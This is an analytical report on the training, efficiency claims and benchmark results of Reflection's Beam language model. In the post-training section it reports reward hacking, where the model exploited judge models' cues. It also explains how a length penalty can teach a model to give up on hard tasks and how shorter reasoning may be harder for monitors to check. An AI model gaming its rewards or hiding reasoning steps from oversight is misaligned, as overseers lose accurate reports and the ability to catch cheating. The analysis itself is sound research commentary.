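Reflection recorded 99 failures during the run, or about one every seven hours. The system recovered from 89 of them automatically. Automatic recovery failed twice, and engineers had to step in. Seven other recovery attempts were interrupted. For the remaining failure, the records don't show whether the recovery was automatic.

Most failures didn't stop the training. About 80% of the hardware was generating rollouts, and when part of it failed, the system could move that work to healthy GPUs while the rest continued. Interrupted rollouts had to restart from the beginning. When one large fault disabled several racks, Reflection lost about 7% of the groups in a batch.

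About 16% of failures affected the training GPUs, and these required restarting the whole job. Reflection saved a 14.5-terabyte checkpoint every two steps, compared with every 250 in pretraining, so a crash could erase at most two steps of training. In one restart that Reflection analyzed, loading the checkpoint took only 12% of the time between the failure and the next completed step.

### Did performance keep rising?

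Reflection says that Beam kept improving as the company increased the computation for RL, "with no sign of a plateau". It tested the model throughout the run on benchmarks whose tasks it had excluded from the RL data, and the scores rose overall. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, the model solved 35% 79% of the way through the run and 41% at the end. In competitive programming, it could reliably solve about 10% of its training problems at the start and 70% at the end, though these figures are less informative because the model trained on those problems.

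Some of the improvement carried over to skills the model wasn't practicing. Its score on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before it trained on any search tasks. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than how to pass particular checkers, perhaps how to break a problem into steps or notice a mistake.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from additional computation alone. Reflection changed the task mixture during the run, and the late gain on DeepSWE overlapped with the addition of harder software tasks. Software scores stayed flat while the model was training on math, science and competitive programming, so more computation didn't improve every skill at every stage. For pretraining, Reflection fitted a curve that predicted the final error from smaller runs. It published no equivalent for RL, so there is little basis for estimating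 what another four weeks would have added.

Reflection also believes that this was one of the largest RL runs by any open lab. That is plausible. Prime Intellect used 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs for INTELLECT-3, a model with more than 100 billion parameters, and Reflection used about 20 times as many GPUs of a newer type. But this is only one comparison, and Reflection provides no figures for its Chinese competitors.

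### From two specialists to Beam

The second specialist learned to follow instructions, converse helpfully, refuse dangerous requests and admit when it didn't know something. Programs can't check most of these behaviors, so judge models supplied much of the reward. Reflection regularly compared the judge models' judgments with those of human raters.

For factual questions, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, declining to answer earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* on average, so answering is better than declining only when *p* is above 0.5. Reflection had first tried five levels of reward, with extra credit for confident correct answers, but the judge inferred confidence from the model's wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reward hacking also undermined the first attempt at training for helpfulness, in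 which quality rose early and then collapsed as the model learned to produce responses the judge favored.

To combine the two specialists, Reflection went back to the mid-trained model and fine-tuned it on examples from both. This new model, the student, then learned by on-policy distillation. It wrote its own rollouts, and one of the specialists calculated how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token. The training software minimized the difference at every position:

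*D* = Σ *s*(*v*) log(*s*(*v*)/*t*(*v*)), over every token *v* in the vocabulary

Here *s*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v* and *t*(*v*) is the specialist's. With two possible tokens, if the student gives each 0.5 and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1, *D* is 0.51. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, *D* falls to 0.04. The student gets detailed guidance on every token it writes, while RL gives one reward for a whole rollout. This makes it possible to pass on the results of a very compute-intensive run with much less compute.

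The agentic specialist guided the student on coding, math, science and search, and the other specialist guided it on conversation, factual questions and safety. For instruction following and long documents, the system chose between the two specialists at random. The trained student is Beam, so the released model did not go through the four-week run itself.

The transfer largely succeeded. Beam scored 40.2% on DeepSWE, below the agentic specialist's 43.4%, but it outscored the specialist 67.1% to 62.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of long software tasks. On a test of reasoning across long documents, Beam scored 78.7%, slightly above the better of its two teachers.

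## Training for shorter answers and the compute saved

According to Park, Reflection concedes that leading open models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are more capable than Beam, and promotes Beam mainly for needing less inference compute. Part of that saving comes from Beam's design, which uses relatively few parameters for each token, and the rest comes from writing fewer tokens. Reflection encouraged shorter answers with a length penalty, which deducts more from the reward the longer an attempt is.

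Models trained to reason write out their working before they answer. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that they usually produce more tokens than conventional language models, so each answer takes more compute. Some of that text helps, but some may be repetition or needless rechecking, which a reward for correctness alone does not penalize.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Reflection's penalty is linear, meaning each token adds the same amount to it, but doesn't give that amount. An invented penalty of 0.03 per 1,000 tokens can still show how the method works and how it can go wrong.

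### How a penalty can teach a model to give up

In an interview with Marshall, Antonoglou warned that a team that applies the penalty "naively" will get a model that "will just learn to not solve the task", because writing less is easier than doing the work. Suppose the reward is:

reward = success − 0.03 × (tokens / 1,000)

Success is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else.

| Behavior | Success rate | Tokens | Average reward |
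|---|---|---|---|
| Trying, early in training | 50% | 20,000 | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 |
| Trying, later in training | 90% | 15,000 | 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 |
| Giving up at once | 0% | 100 | −0.003 |

Early in training, the model solves half the tasks it tries, yet it would get a higher reward by giving up. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, trying is the better choice only if the success rate is above about 60%. At 15,000 tokens, the threshold falls to about 45%, and a model that succeeds 90% of the time is far above it. Training that makes the model more accurate and more concise therefore removes the incentive to give up.

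Getting that far is difficult because Reflection's algorithm judges each attempt against others at the same task. Suppose that, at the early stage, two of five attempts succeed, two fail and one gives up. The mean reward is about −0.08, so the successes are 0.48 above the mean, giving up is 0.08 above it and the failures are 0.52 below it. Training therefore makes both success and giving up more likely.

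The outcome depends on whether the model learns to give up faster than it learns to fix bugs. Giving up takes one short decision at the start, while fixing a bug can take hundreds of correct steps. If the model's success rate rises quickly enough, trying becomes the better choice before giving up becomes a habit. Otherwise, more training strengthens the habit, and the model gets fewer real attempts to learn from.

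Antonoglou said that Reflection avoided this by running a very large amount of reinforcement learning, after which a model can both solve the task and stay brief. The example supports this, but only if the penalty is small enough, or the tasks easy enough, for the model to improve. Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi k1.5* (2025) that a length penalty could slow the early part of training, so the company first trained without one and added it later.

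A length penalty can teach the model to give up on very hard tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, the shortest one earns the highest reward, whereas without the penalty the model would learn nothing from the group. Suppose that three attempts fail after 18,000, 20,000 and 22,000 tokens, and on a fourth the model gives up after 100. In the usual form of the algorithm, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the fourth attempt has an advantage of 1.71, about as much as a single success gets in a group of four without a penalty. Reflection removed tasks that its model almost never solved, which would have made such groups less common.

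### Penalizing only the successes

Another way to avoid the problem is to deduct for length only when an attempt succeeds:

reward = success × (1 − 0.03 × tokens / 1,000)

Early in training, trying now earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on average, and giving up earns nothing. Trying is better at any success rate above zero, as long as a solution takes fewer than about 33,000 tokens. Beyond that length, this simple formula would make a correct solution worth less than a wrong one, so a practical version needs to cap the deduction.

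Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a limited penalty of this kind. They compared the length of each correct answer with that of other correct answers to the same question, so a long answer to a hard question could avoid a large deduction. A correct answer of any length earned more than a wrong one.

The drawback is that failures are penalized equally at any length, so a model has no incentive to stop when an attempt is hopeless. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task can waste a lot of its user's money. Reflection kept the deduction on failed attempts, which discourages this waste but, as Antonoglou described, creates an incentive to give up.

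### The reasoning-effort setting

Reflection combined the penalty with a number called reasoning effort, which was given to the model with each task and set the token budget for the rollout. If the model used up the budget, the system ended the rollout and gave no credit for correctness. Training at many settings taught the model to adapt the length of its work to the budget. Beam's users can choose the setting.

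The budget makes the model finish in time, while the penalty encourages it to finish early even when it has tokens to spare. With a budget of 15,000 tokens and the invented penalty above, a solution that needs 16,000 tokens gets no credit for success. One that takes 14,000 tokens earns 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, and one that takes 8,000 earns 0.76. At a low setting, the best strategy may be to try the most likely fix immediately. A higher setting leaves room to write extra tests or compare several approaches.

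Aggarwal and Welleck tried a similar idea in *L1* (2025). They trained small models to follow a length instruction in the prompt, which let users trade accuracy for compute fairly smoothly.

Reflection found the same trade-off on DeepSWE. At the end of the reinforcement learning (RL) run, the model's score kept improving as the effort setting rose to 512, where it solved 41% of the tasks. RL also extended the range over which more effort helped, so training made additional tokens more useful as well as making the model briefer.

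Reflection measured this on the agentic specialist, so the exact relationship between effort and score could be somewhat different in Beam itself.

### Whether Beam gave anything up

When Marshall asked what Beam had given up to produce shorter answers, Antonoglou replied, "You don't give up anything." Reflection has some evidence for this. After RL, the model scored higher on DeepSWE than it had before at similar output lengths, and it reached similar scores with fewer tokens.

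The late improvement also didn't come from steadily longer responses. After the run was 52% complete, the median response length varied by less than 5% as long as the mixture of tasks stayed the same. It changed more when Reflection altered the mixture, mostly because Reflection added longer agent tasks.

But these results compare the model before and after RL, which changed much more than the length of its answers. Testing Antonoglou's statement would take two training runs that differ only in the penalty, to see whether the model trained without it solves more tasks with no limit on tokens.

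There is good reason to expect some loss of accuracy. In the invented example, 5,000 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.15, so they raise the average reward only if they increase the chance of success by more than 15 percentage points. A 5,000-token final check that raises the chance from 90% to 95% would lower the average reward, and training would discourage it. With a penalty of 0.001 per 1,000 tokens, the deduction would be only 0.005, and the same check would raise the average reward. A penalty can remove useless text without reducing accuracy, but it also removes useful text when the benefit is smaller than the deduction. How much accuracy Beam lost this way depends on the coefficient, which Reflection hasn't published.

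Results from other models suggest that training for shorter answers slightly reduces accuracy. Arora and Zanette greatly reduced the compute that two open reasoning models used at inference while keeping most of their accuracy. Antonoglou's statement is reasonable if he meant that Beam improved overall while learning to be brief. It is too strong as a general claim about length penalties, and it doesn't apply to a user who chooses a low effort setting.

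Shorter answers may also make a model's reasoning harder to check, which accuracy scores don't measure. People can read the written reasoning to see how the model reached an answer or whether it considered cheating. Reflection didn't penalize suspicious reasoning, and a length penalty doesn't target it. But a length penalty rewards the model for leaving out steps, which may include some that a reader would need.

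In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI studied how well a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning, and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model at high effort could match the abilities of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it used more total compute. This suggests that Beam's reasoning may be less informative at low effort settings. The stable response lengths late in the run are mild evidence that the reasoning wasn't steadily disappearing, but they don't show whether the important steps are still there. Because the weights are public, outside researchers can run the same kind of test on Beam at different effort settings.

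### Three to four times less compute

Reflection says that Beam roughly matches GLM-5.2 on difficult reasoning tests with only a quarter to a third of the inference compute. Pogorelec (2026), in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, gives the formula behind this claim:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × average number of generated tokens

The factor of 2 is there because the model uses each active parameter for roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. With 23.4 billion active parameters, Beam needs about 47 billion operations for each token it writes. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI, so it needs about 80 billion operations, or 1.7 times as many. Dividing Reflection's total by 1.7 gives the part of the saving that comes from shorter answers.

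| Total saving | From fewer active parameters | From fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |

The two effects multiply. If Beam wrote 10,000 tokens where GLM-5.2 wrote 20,000, GLM-5.2 would need 1.7 × 2 = 3.4 times as much compute, which is within the range Reflection claims. That range implies that Beam writes about 43% to 57% as many tokens as GLM-5.2.

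The length penalty can explain only the compute saved by generating fewer tokens. Reflection set the number of active parameters before pretraining, so Beam would have kept its advantage in active parameters even if its answers were as long as GLM-5.2's. The difference in tokens also depends on how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, so it doesn't measure the penalty's effect.

The comparison also depends on the effort settings. Suppose a rival model scores 70 with 12,000 tokens at a low setting and 71 with 30,000 at a high one, and Beam scores 71 with 13,000. Beam uses less than half as many tokens as the rival's high setting for the same score, but slightly more than the low setting for one more point. Differences between settings can be large in practice. Muse Spark Open uses its highest effort setting by default, and Marshall reported that Hugging Face advises developers to lower it for easy tasks.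 A curve of each model's scores at several settings would be a fairer comparison than one point per model.

The scores in Reflection's comparison also come from more than one tester. Pogorelec says the competing models' scores came from DataCurve and Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently. Differences in test software or token limits could affect the scores and answer lengths.

### A missing competitor

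Reflection's chart of scores and generated tokens covers GLM-5.2, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Muse Glimmer. As Marshall pointed out, it omits DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast model for everyday work and so one of Beam's most direct competitors. Park describes the two models as similar in size, and DeepSeek's scores higher on most of the benchmarks Reflection reported for both.

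Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compares favorably with V4.1 Flash and cited Artificial Analysis as support, but the firm's comment was about open models in general and didn't mention DeepSeek. A higher-scoring model could also be better value than Beam despite writing more tokens, if it solves tasks on which Beam fails. The chart supports the claim that Beam is more efficient than several well-known open models, but it doesn't show that Beam is the most efficient in its class.

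### What the estimate leaves out

Reflection calls its figure an approximate comparison of compute and says it doesn't measure inference cost. Pogorelec notes that the formula leaves out the compute used for processing the prompt and for attention, as well as the overhead of running the model on a server.

The prompt matters most for agents, which often read far more than they write. Suppose Beam and GLM-5.2 each read 100,000 tokens of code and command output while fixing a bug, and the server processes each token once. Suppose also that Beam writes 10,000 tokens and GLM-5.2 writes 20,000.

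| Calculation | Beam (quadrillion operations) | GLM-5.2 (quadrillion operations) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens only | 0.47 | 1.60 | 3.4 |
| Generated tokens and tokens read | 5.15 | 9.60 | 1.9 |

Beam still needs less compute, but its advantage falls by almost half. As the input grows further, the compute ratio approaches 1.7, the ratio of the models' active parameters, and answer length has little effect. Reflection's estimate is therefore a better guide to a math problem with a short question and a long solution than to work on a large code repository. A more efficient agent might also process less input, by finding the right file sooner or running fewer commands, but a count of generated tokens wouldn't include that saving.

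Attention adds little computation in short texts. Beam's nine global layers need an estimated 4 billion operations to process a new token after 20,000 earlier ones, which adds 9% to the 47 billion in Reflection's parameter-based formula. At around 210,000 tokens, they double the total. GLM-5.2's sparse attention avoids much of this work, which could narrow Beam's advantage in very long sessions.

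Serving overhead includes moving parameters from memory to the processors, sending data between GPUs and keeping spare capacity for busy periods. When a server has few users, its GPUs can spend much of their time waiting for data, so a model that needs half as much arithmetic won't necessarily cost half as much to run. The formula also ignores two things that can favor Beam. GLM-5.2 has about 50% more parameters in total, so it needs more memory at the same precision, and Beam can use a small companion model to speed up its text generation.

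### The cost of a finished task

Developers usually pay for tokens, not arithmetic operations. Marshall gives a hypothetical example in which one model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 tokens to fix a bug, while another costs $2 per million but uses only 10,000. The fix costs 3 cents with the first model and 2 cents with the second, despite the second's higher price per token.

Most providers charge different prices for reading and writing, and some attempts fail. If a user can recognize failures and repeat them, the average cost of a success is roughly:

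cost per solved task = (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price) / success rate

Accounting for the success rate prevents a model from appearing efficient just because it stops before solving the task. A model that writes 10,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time generates 20,000 tokens per solved task, while one that writes 15,000 and succeeds 90% of the time generates about 16,700.

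A model's input can cost more than its output. On the day Meta's Muse Spark Open was released, four providers on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for it. At those prices, an attempt that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs 25 cents for input and 8.5 cents for output, so halving the output would lower the total by only 13%.

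As Marshall noted, Meta hasn't published how many tokens its model uses per task. Reflection was still deciding what to charge for Beam when it released the weights on October 16. Its own service was free during a public beta, and partners such as the hosting company Baseten set their own prices. A provider can charge less for a model that needs less compute, but it doesn't have to.

Artificial Analysis provided the main independent evidence on Beam's token use. On October 5 it announced that Reflection had given it access to the model and that early signs were good. In the post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026), the firm said it expected Beam to be among "the most token-efficient open models we've seen for its level of intelligence". It was still testing Beam and gave no figures.

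The qualification "for its level of intelligence" proved important. FutureSearch later reported that Beam scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines performance on several kinds of tasks, and ranked 11th of the 12 open-weight models listed. On the version of the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on October 27, the leading model scored 58 and the best open-weight model 46. If Beam's 18 is on the same scale, the early praise compares it with much weaker models than those at the top. The index score also doesn't measure how many tokens Beam used or what each task cost. Without those figures, there is no independent number to compare with Reflection's estimate of a three- to fourfold saving.

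## Benchmark results

The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with seven other open models on 22 benchmarks. Beam scored higher than the two other Western models, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, on most tests and came close to GLM-5.2. The other four Chinese models beat Beam on nearly every test.

### What the tests ask

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete original software engineering tasks |
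| SWE-Bench Pro v1 | Complete long software engineering tasks in existing code (731 tasks) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks using a command line |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows that span several applications |
| MCP-Atlas | Use tools on real servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software |
| τ³ banking | Handle a bank's customer support requests, looking up the rules and using tools |
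| BrowseComp | Find obscure information on the web |
| AIME 2026 | Solve competition mathematics problems |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many academic subjects, without tools |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions that a program can check |
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer short factual questions |

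### The scorecard

The scores are percentages from Reflection's November tables. A dash means that Reflection gives no score.

| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Qwen 3.8 Max | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 43.3 | 44.0 | 61.0 | 51.0 | 74.2 | – | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro v1 | 66.1 | 62.1 | – | 67.7 | – | 54.3 | 46.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 90.6 | 63.8 | 56.4 |
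| AutomationBench | 39.3 | 26.2 | 48.2 | 39.8 | 54.8 | – | – |
| MCP-Atlas | 80.8 | 77.8 | 84.2 | 84.5 | – | 76.0 | 63.1 |
| τ³ banking | 36.1 | 37.1 | – | 55.2 | – | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| BrowseComp | 76.8 | – | – | – | – | 77.1 | 44.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 97.7 | 99.2 | – | – | – | 97.1 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.6 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 90.9 | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.0 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 43.6 | 39.1 | 29.7 | 26.7 |
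| CritPt | 16.3 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| IFBench | 79.6 | 73.3 | – | 82.8 | – | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.8 | 40.9 | 44.5 | – | 44.5 | 43.9 | 35.8 |

The next table counts results across all 22 benchmarks, except for one doubtful row on a test called SWE Atlas.

| Compared with | Tests with both scores | Beam higher | Beam lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 16 | 14 | 2 |
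| Inkling | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Reflection says that Beam "advances the Western open-weight frontier". The comparison with Inkling supports this claim for coding and hard reasoning. Beam has about half as many parameters as Inkling but scored 16 points higher on Terminal-Bench and solved three times as many CritPt problems. Inkling did slightly better on BrowseComp, instruction following and both tests of factual knowledge, which fits Beam's heavy training on code and technical text. The scorecard does not include Meta's Muse Spark Open. Marshall reported that neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench.

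Beam and GLM-5.2 are close overall but have different strengths. Beam leads by 13 points on AutomationBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro, while GLM-5.2 leads on all four math and science tests with scores for both models. Its lead is small on AIME and GPQA Diamond, where both models score near the maximum, but is more than 4 points on both Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, where scores have more room to differ. Reflection's claim that Beam roughly matches GLM-5.2 on difficult reasoning with much less compute is therefore slightly overstated.

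GLM-5.2 was also no longer Z.ai's best model. Reflection lists GLM-5.3 at the same size, and it scored 17 points higher on DeepSWE.

Reflection says Beam "approaches" Qwen 3.8 Max on coding and agent tasks. Beam is within 2 points on AutomationBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but 8 points behind on DeepSWE and 19 behind on τ³ banking. Qwen is far larger, with 95 billion active parameters, so even the moderate gaps are respectable for Beam.

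Beam fares worse against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 31 percentage points more of the DeepSWE tasks and uses only 16 billion active parameters per token. By Reflection's compute formula, DeepSeek's model could write up to 46% more tokens than Beam in an answer without using more compute. Beam did better on CritPt and on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

### Scores that changed after the announcement

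Reflection's October 5 post gave slightly different scores for Beam than the technical report does, and Park copied the post's scores into the PyTorchKR review. Of the 12 coding, tool and search scores, six are higher in the report, five are lower and one is the same. The competitors' scores are identical in both. The report's evaluation chapter gives no reason for the changes, which could come from a later version of the model or from running the tests again.

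| Test | October 5 | November | Effect on Beam's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 44.4 | 43.3 | Drops below GLM-5.2 (44.0) |
| τ³ banking | 38.0 | 36.1 | Drops below GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 (both 37.1) |
| BrowseComp | 77.4 | 76.8 | Drops below Inkling (77.1) |
| SWE-Bench Pro v1 | 65.5 | 66.1 | None |
| MCP-Atlas | 78.7 | 80.8 | None |
| AutomationBench | 37.0 | 39.3 | None |

None of these changes exceeds 2.3 points, yet they reversed four comparisons. Leads of a point or two on this scorecard mean very little.

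Chance alone can produce differences of this size. If a benchmark has *n* tasks and a model solves a share *p* of them, the standard error of its score is approximately:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Beam scored 66.1% on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro v1, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 1.6-point gap to Qwen could easily be due to chance. Reflection also used a hard version of the revised test, SWE-Bench Pro v2, made up of 51 tasks that at least two of five reference model families had failed. Beam solved 39 of these tasks (76.5%) and GLM-5.3 solved 43 (84.3%). The standard error on this hard version is about 6 points.

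Beam scores 40.2% on DeepSWE in the comparison with its specialist models, 3 points lower than on the November scorecard. Differences in settings or in the version of the test could explain the gap, but it is another reason to treat Beam's DeepSWE score as somewhere in the low forties.

### A probable copying error

SWE Atlas Codebase QnA tests how well a model can answer technical questions about a large program by running it and reading many files. Reflection lists scores of 61.0 for GLM-5.3 and 68.0 for Kimi K3, identical to their DeepSWE scores. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone probably copied the DeepSWE scores into the wrong row.

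The same numbers appear in Park's copy and in the technical report, so the mistake didn't originate with Park. Reflection changed Beam's score in that row from 34.6 to 31.8 without changing the other two scores. If the row is wrong, Beam's apparent deficit of about 30 points on SWE Atlas has no basis. The row contains no other competitors' scores, so it can't be used to rank Beam.

### Limits of the comparison

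Reflection gives no score for 57 (37%) of the 154 possible results for the seven competitors. Neither Inkling nor Nemotron 3 Ultra has a score on DeepSWE, one of the most demanding coding tests included, so readers can't tell from the scorecard whether Beam leads the Western models on that test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has only ten scores, none of them for web search.

Reflection ran Beam at a reasoning effort of 512, the top of the range in its published effort curves. According to Park, the October tables didn't give sources for most competitors' scores. Those competitors' models may have run with different harnesses, time limits or effort settings.

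Reflection's tests of base models, which haven't yet had post-training, show how much the harness can affect scores. Beam Base had no standard format for calling tools, so the harness let each model write its commands as plain text. Beam Base and MiMo-V2.5-Pro's base model could do this, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's and Nemotron 3 Ultra's couldn't, and they received no scores on those tests. Their failure reflects the command format more than their programming knowledge. The finished models are more adaptable, but most developers train and test theirs in a familiar harness.

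The search scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. On BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, Reflection used context management that let Beam continue searching with a nearly empty context. The harness also prompted Beam to answer before it ran out of turns. Both features are reasonable in a real product, but the reminder to answer can raise the score without making the model better at searching, because an unanswered question scores zero. Competitors' scores are comparable only if their harnesses had similar features.

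According to Park, AA-Omniscience is the only row that Reflection marked as its own measurement. The test rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones, but does not penalize admitting ignorance. Beam scored 10.8, behind GLM-5.3 at 22.6 and Inkling at 14.2, and ahead of Nemotron 3 Ultra at 8.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 6.6. The row may be more consistent than the others because Reflection tested every model in it, but Reflection also chose its competitors' settings and used only the public questions, which a model could most easily have seen in training.

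Reflection tried to keep test questions out of Beam's post-training tasks. It broke each text into overlapping runs of seven characters and measured the similarity of two texts *A* and *B*:

*J* = runs found in both *A* and *B* / runs found in either

It removed training tasks whose similarity *J* to a test question was at least 0.80. This catches lightly edited copies but can miss a question inside a longer text. If a training task contained an entire test question and an equal amount of new text, *J* would be only about 0.5.

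Better evidence against contamination comes from private tests that Reflection built from material such as licensed code that had never been public. Beam Base led the other base models by more on these tests than on public benchmarks. If leaked questions had been inflating its public scores, its lead should have been smaller on the private tests. These results cover only the base model, though, and Reflection chose the subjects, most of which it had emphasized in training.

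### Independent results

The broadest outside measurement is the Artificial Analysis index, on which FutureSearch tracked Beam's results:

| Date (2026) | Index version | Beam's score |
|---|---|---|
| October 16 | 4.3.2 | 30 |
| November 13 | 5 | 17.7 |
| November 24–25 | 5.0.2 | 18 |

Beam's index scores of 30 in October and 18 in November aren't comparable and don't show that the model got worse, because Artificial Analysis launched a new version of the index with a different scale on October 27. The new version uses nine tests, including AA-Briefcase, a set of private tasks covering long business projects. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* also lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a hard subset of a newer CritPt, whereas Reflection had used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the original CritPt.

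Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on November 26, with a score of 46 to 47. Tencent's Hy4 scored 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 to 33, and Beam scored 18. FutureSearch doesn't give the effort setting for Beam's result.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is ahead of Beam on both the index and Reflection's scorecard, but the gap looks much wider on the index. This is partly because easier tests compress differences between strong models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Beam failed about twice as many tasks as DeepSeek, but their scores of 80.1% and 90.6% look fairly close. A harder test has fewer tasks that both models can solve, and the weaker model's score falls further. The index is probably a better guide than the scorecard for using Beam near the limit of its abilities, though the older benchmarks may be closer to routine coding.

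On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark for tax work, Beam scored 1.2% at its "Max" setting, while Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra each scored 0.4%. All three models failed almost completely. The order matches Reflection's results, but the scores would fit three successes in about 250 attempts for Beam and one for each of the others, which is too few to establish a ranking.

### Which training stage produced the ability?

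A final benchmark score reflects all the training stages together. Measuring each stage's effect requires scores from before and after it, under the same test conditions.

Reflection published some of Beam's benchmark results. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual test whether a model can fix reported problems in real software, and the second covers nine programming languages.

| Test | Beam Base | Beam |
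|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2 | 81.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32.1 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 63.7 | 97.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.4 | 90.6 |

Beam had much of its ability before post-training. Beam Base solved nearly two-thirds of the AIME problems, while the best of the other three base models solved 11.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, Beam Base scored 72.6% and Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model scored 79.1%. Mid-training on worked technical problems probably contributed to Beam Base's combination of unusually strong mathematics and unexceptional general knowledge. The scores can't confirm this because they were all measured after mid-training.

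The improvement from Beam Base to Beam may also overstate how much post-training improved the model's skills. The finished model had a proper tool format and a high effort setting, which may account for some of its 46-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual.

Even with intermediate results, it is difficult to attribute Beam's gain on BrowseComp to specific changes. The agentic specialist scored 57.9 when search tasks entered the RL run, and the finished Beam scored 76.8. Between those two tests, the specialist trained on search tasks and was distilled into Beam. Reflection also lowered the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, from 1.0 to 0.7. The final score also benefits from context management. Search training is the most natural explanation for much of the gain, but measuring its share would require testing the specialist just before and just after that training,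 and then Beam itself, with the same harness and settings each time.

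## Released weights, faster serving and fine-tuning

Reflection published Beam on October 16 in three versions, each holding the same model at a different numerical precision. According to Deutscher, the release included the fine-tuning recipes, the tools for measuring their effects, the drafter (the small model that speeds up text generation) and configurations for several popular serving engines, the programs that run a model for many users at once. It also included fused kernels, pieces of GPU code that combine several steps of the calculation into one. Reflection has also made a version of its Mirror harness public.

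Deutscher mentions no release of Beam Base, the training data, the reinforcement learning tasks or the training code. Keeping the data and training code private would fit Reflection's earlier plans, but the company may still release the tasks, since it has committed to releasing reinforcement learning environments. Without Beam Base, other developers have to start from the finished model, including the behaviors trained into it.

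### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Beam's standard version uses the 16-bit format BF16. Quantization rounds the parameters to formats with fewer bits, which saves memory and speeds up the model but makes it somewhat less accurate. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the actual file sizes, which are converted to gigabytes here.

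| Version | Bits per parameter | Size if every parameter used the format | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 1,003 GB | 1,003 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | 501 GB | 503 GB |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 282 GB | about 294 GB |

An FP8 number can be no larger than 448, and the gaps between neighboring values widen as the numbers grow. Reflection therefore gave each row of a weight matrix its own scale, equal to the row's largest weight divided by 448. If the largest weight is 0.896, the scale is 0.002. A weight of 0.3 in that row becomes 0.3/0.002 = 150, which rounds to 144, the nearest FP8 value. When the model runs, the software multiplies 144 by the scale to get 0.288. The FP8 version scales and rounds the inputs to these matrices in the same way, with a new scale for every token. The vocabulary matrices stay at 16 bits, which accounts for most of the extra 2 GB.

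Nvidia's NVFP4 format is much coarser. Apart from the sign, its 4-bit numbers can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale, which adds half a bit per weight. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.46 becomes 4.6, rounds to 4 and is read back as 0.40.

Because the rounding is so coarse, the choice of scale matters. The simplest method sets the scale so that the largest weight in each block fits exactly. Reflection used an Nvidia method called Local Hessian, which searches for the scale that changes a layer's output least on sample text. The sample was 1,000 long agent transcripts, mostly of software engineering, and the process took about six hours on eight GPUs.

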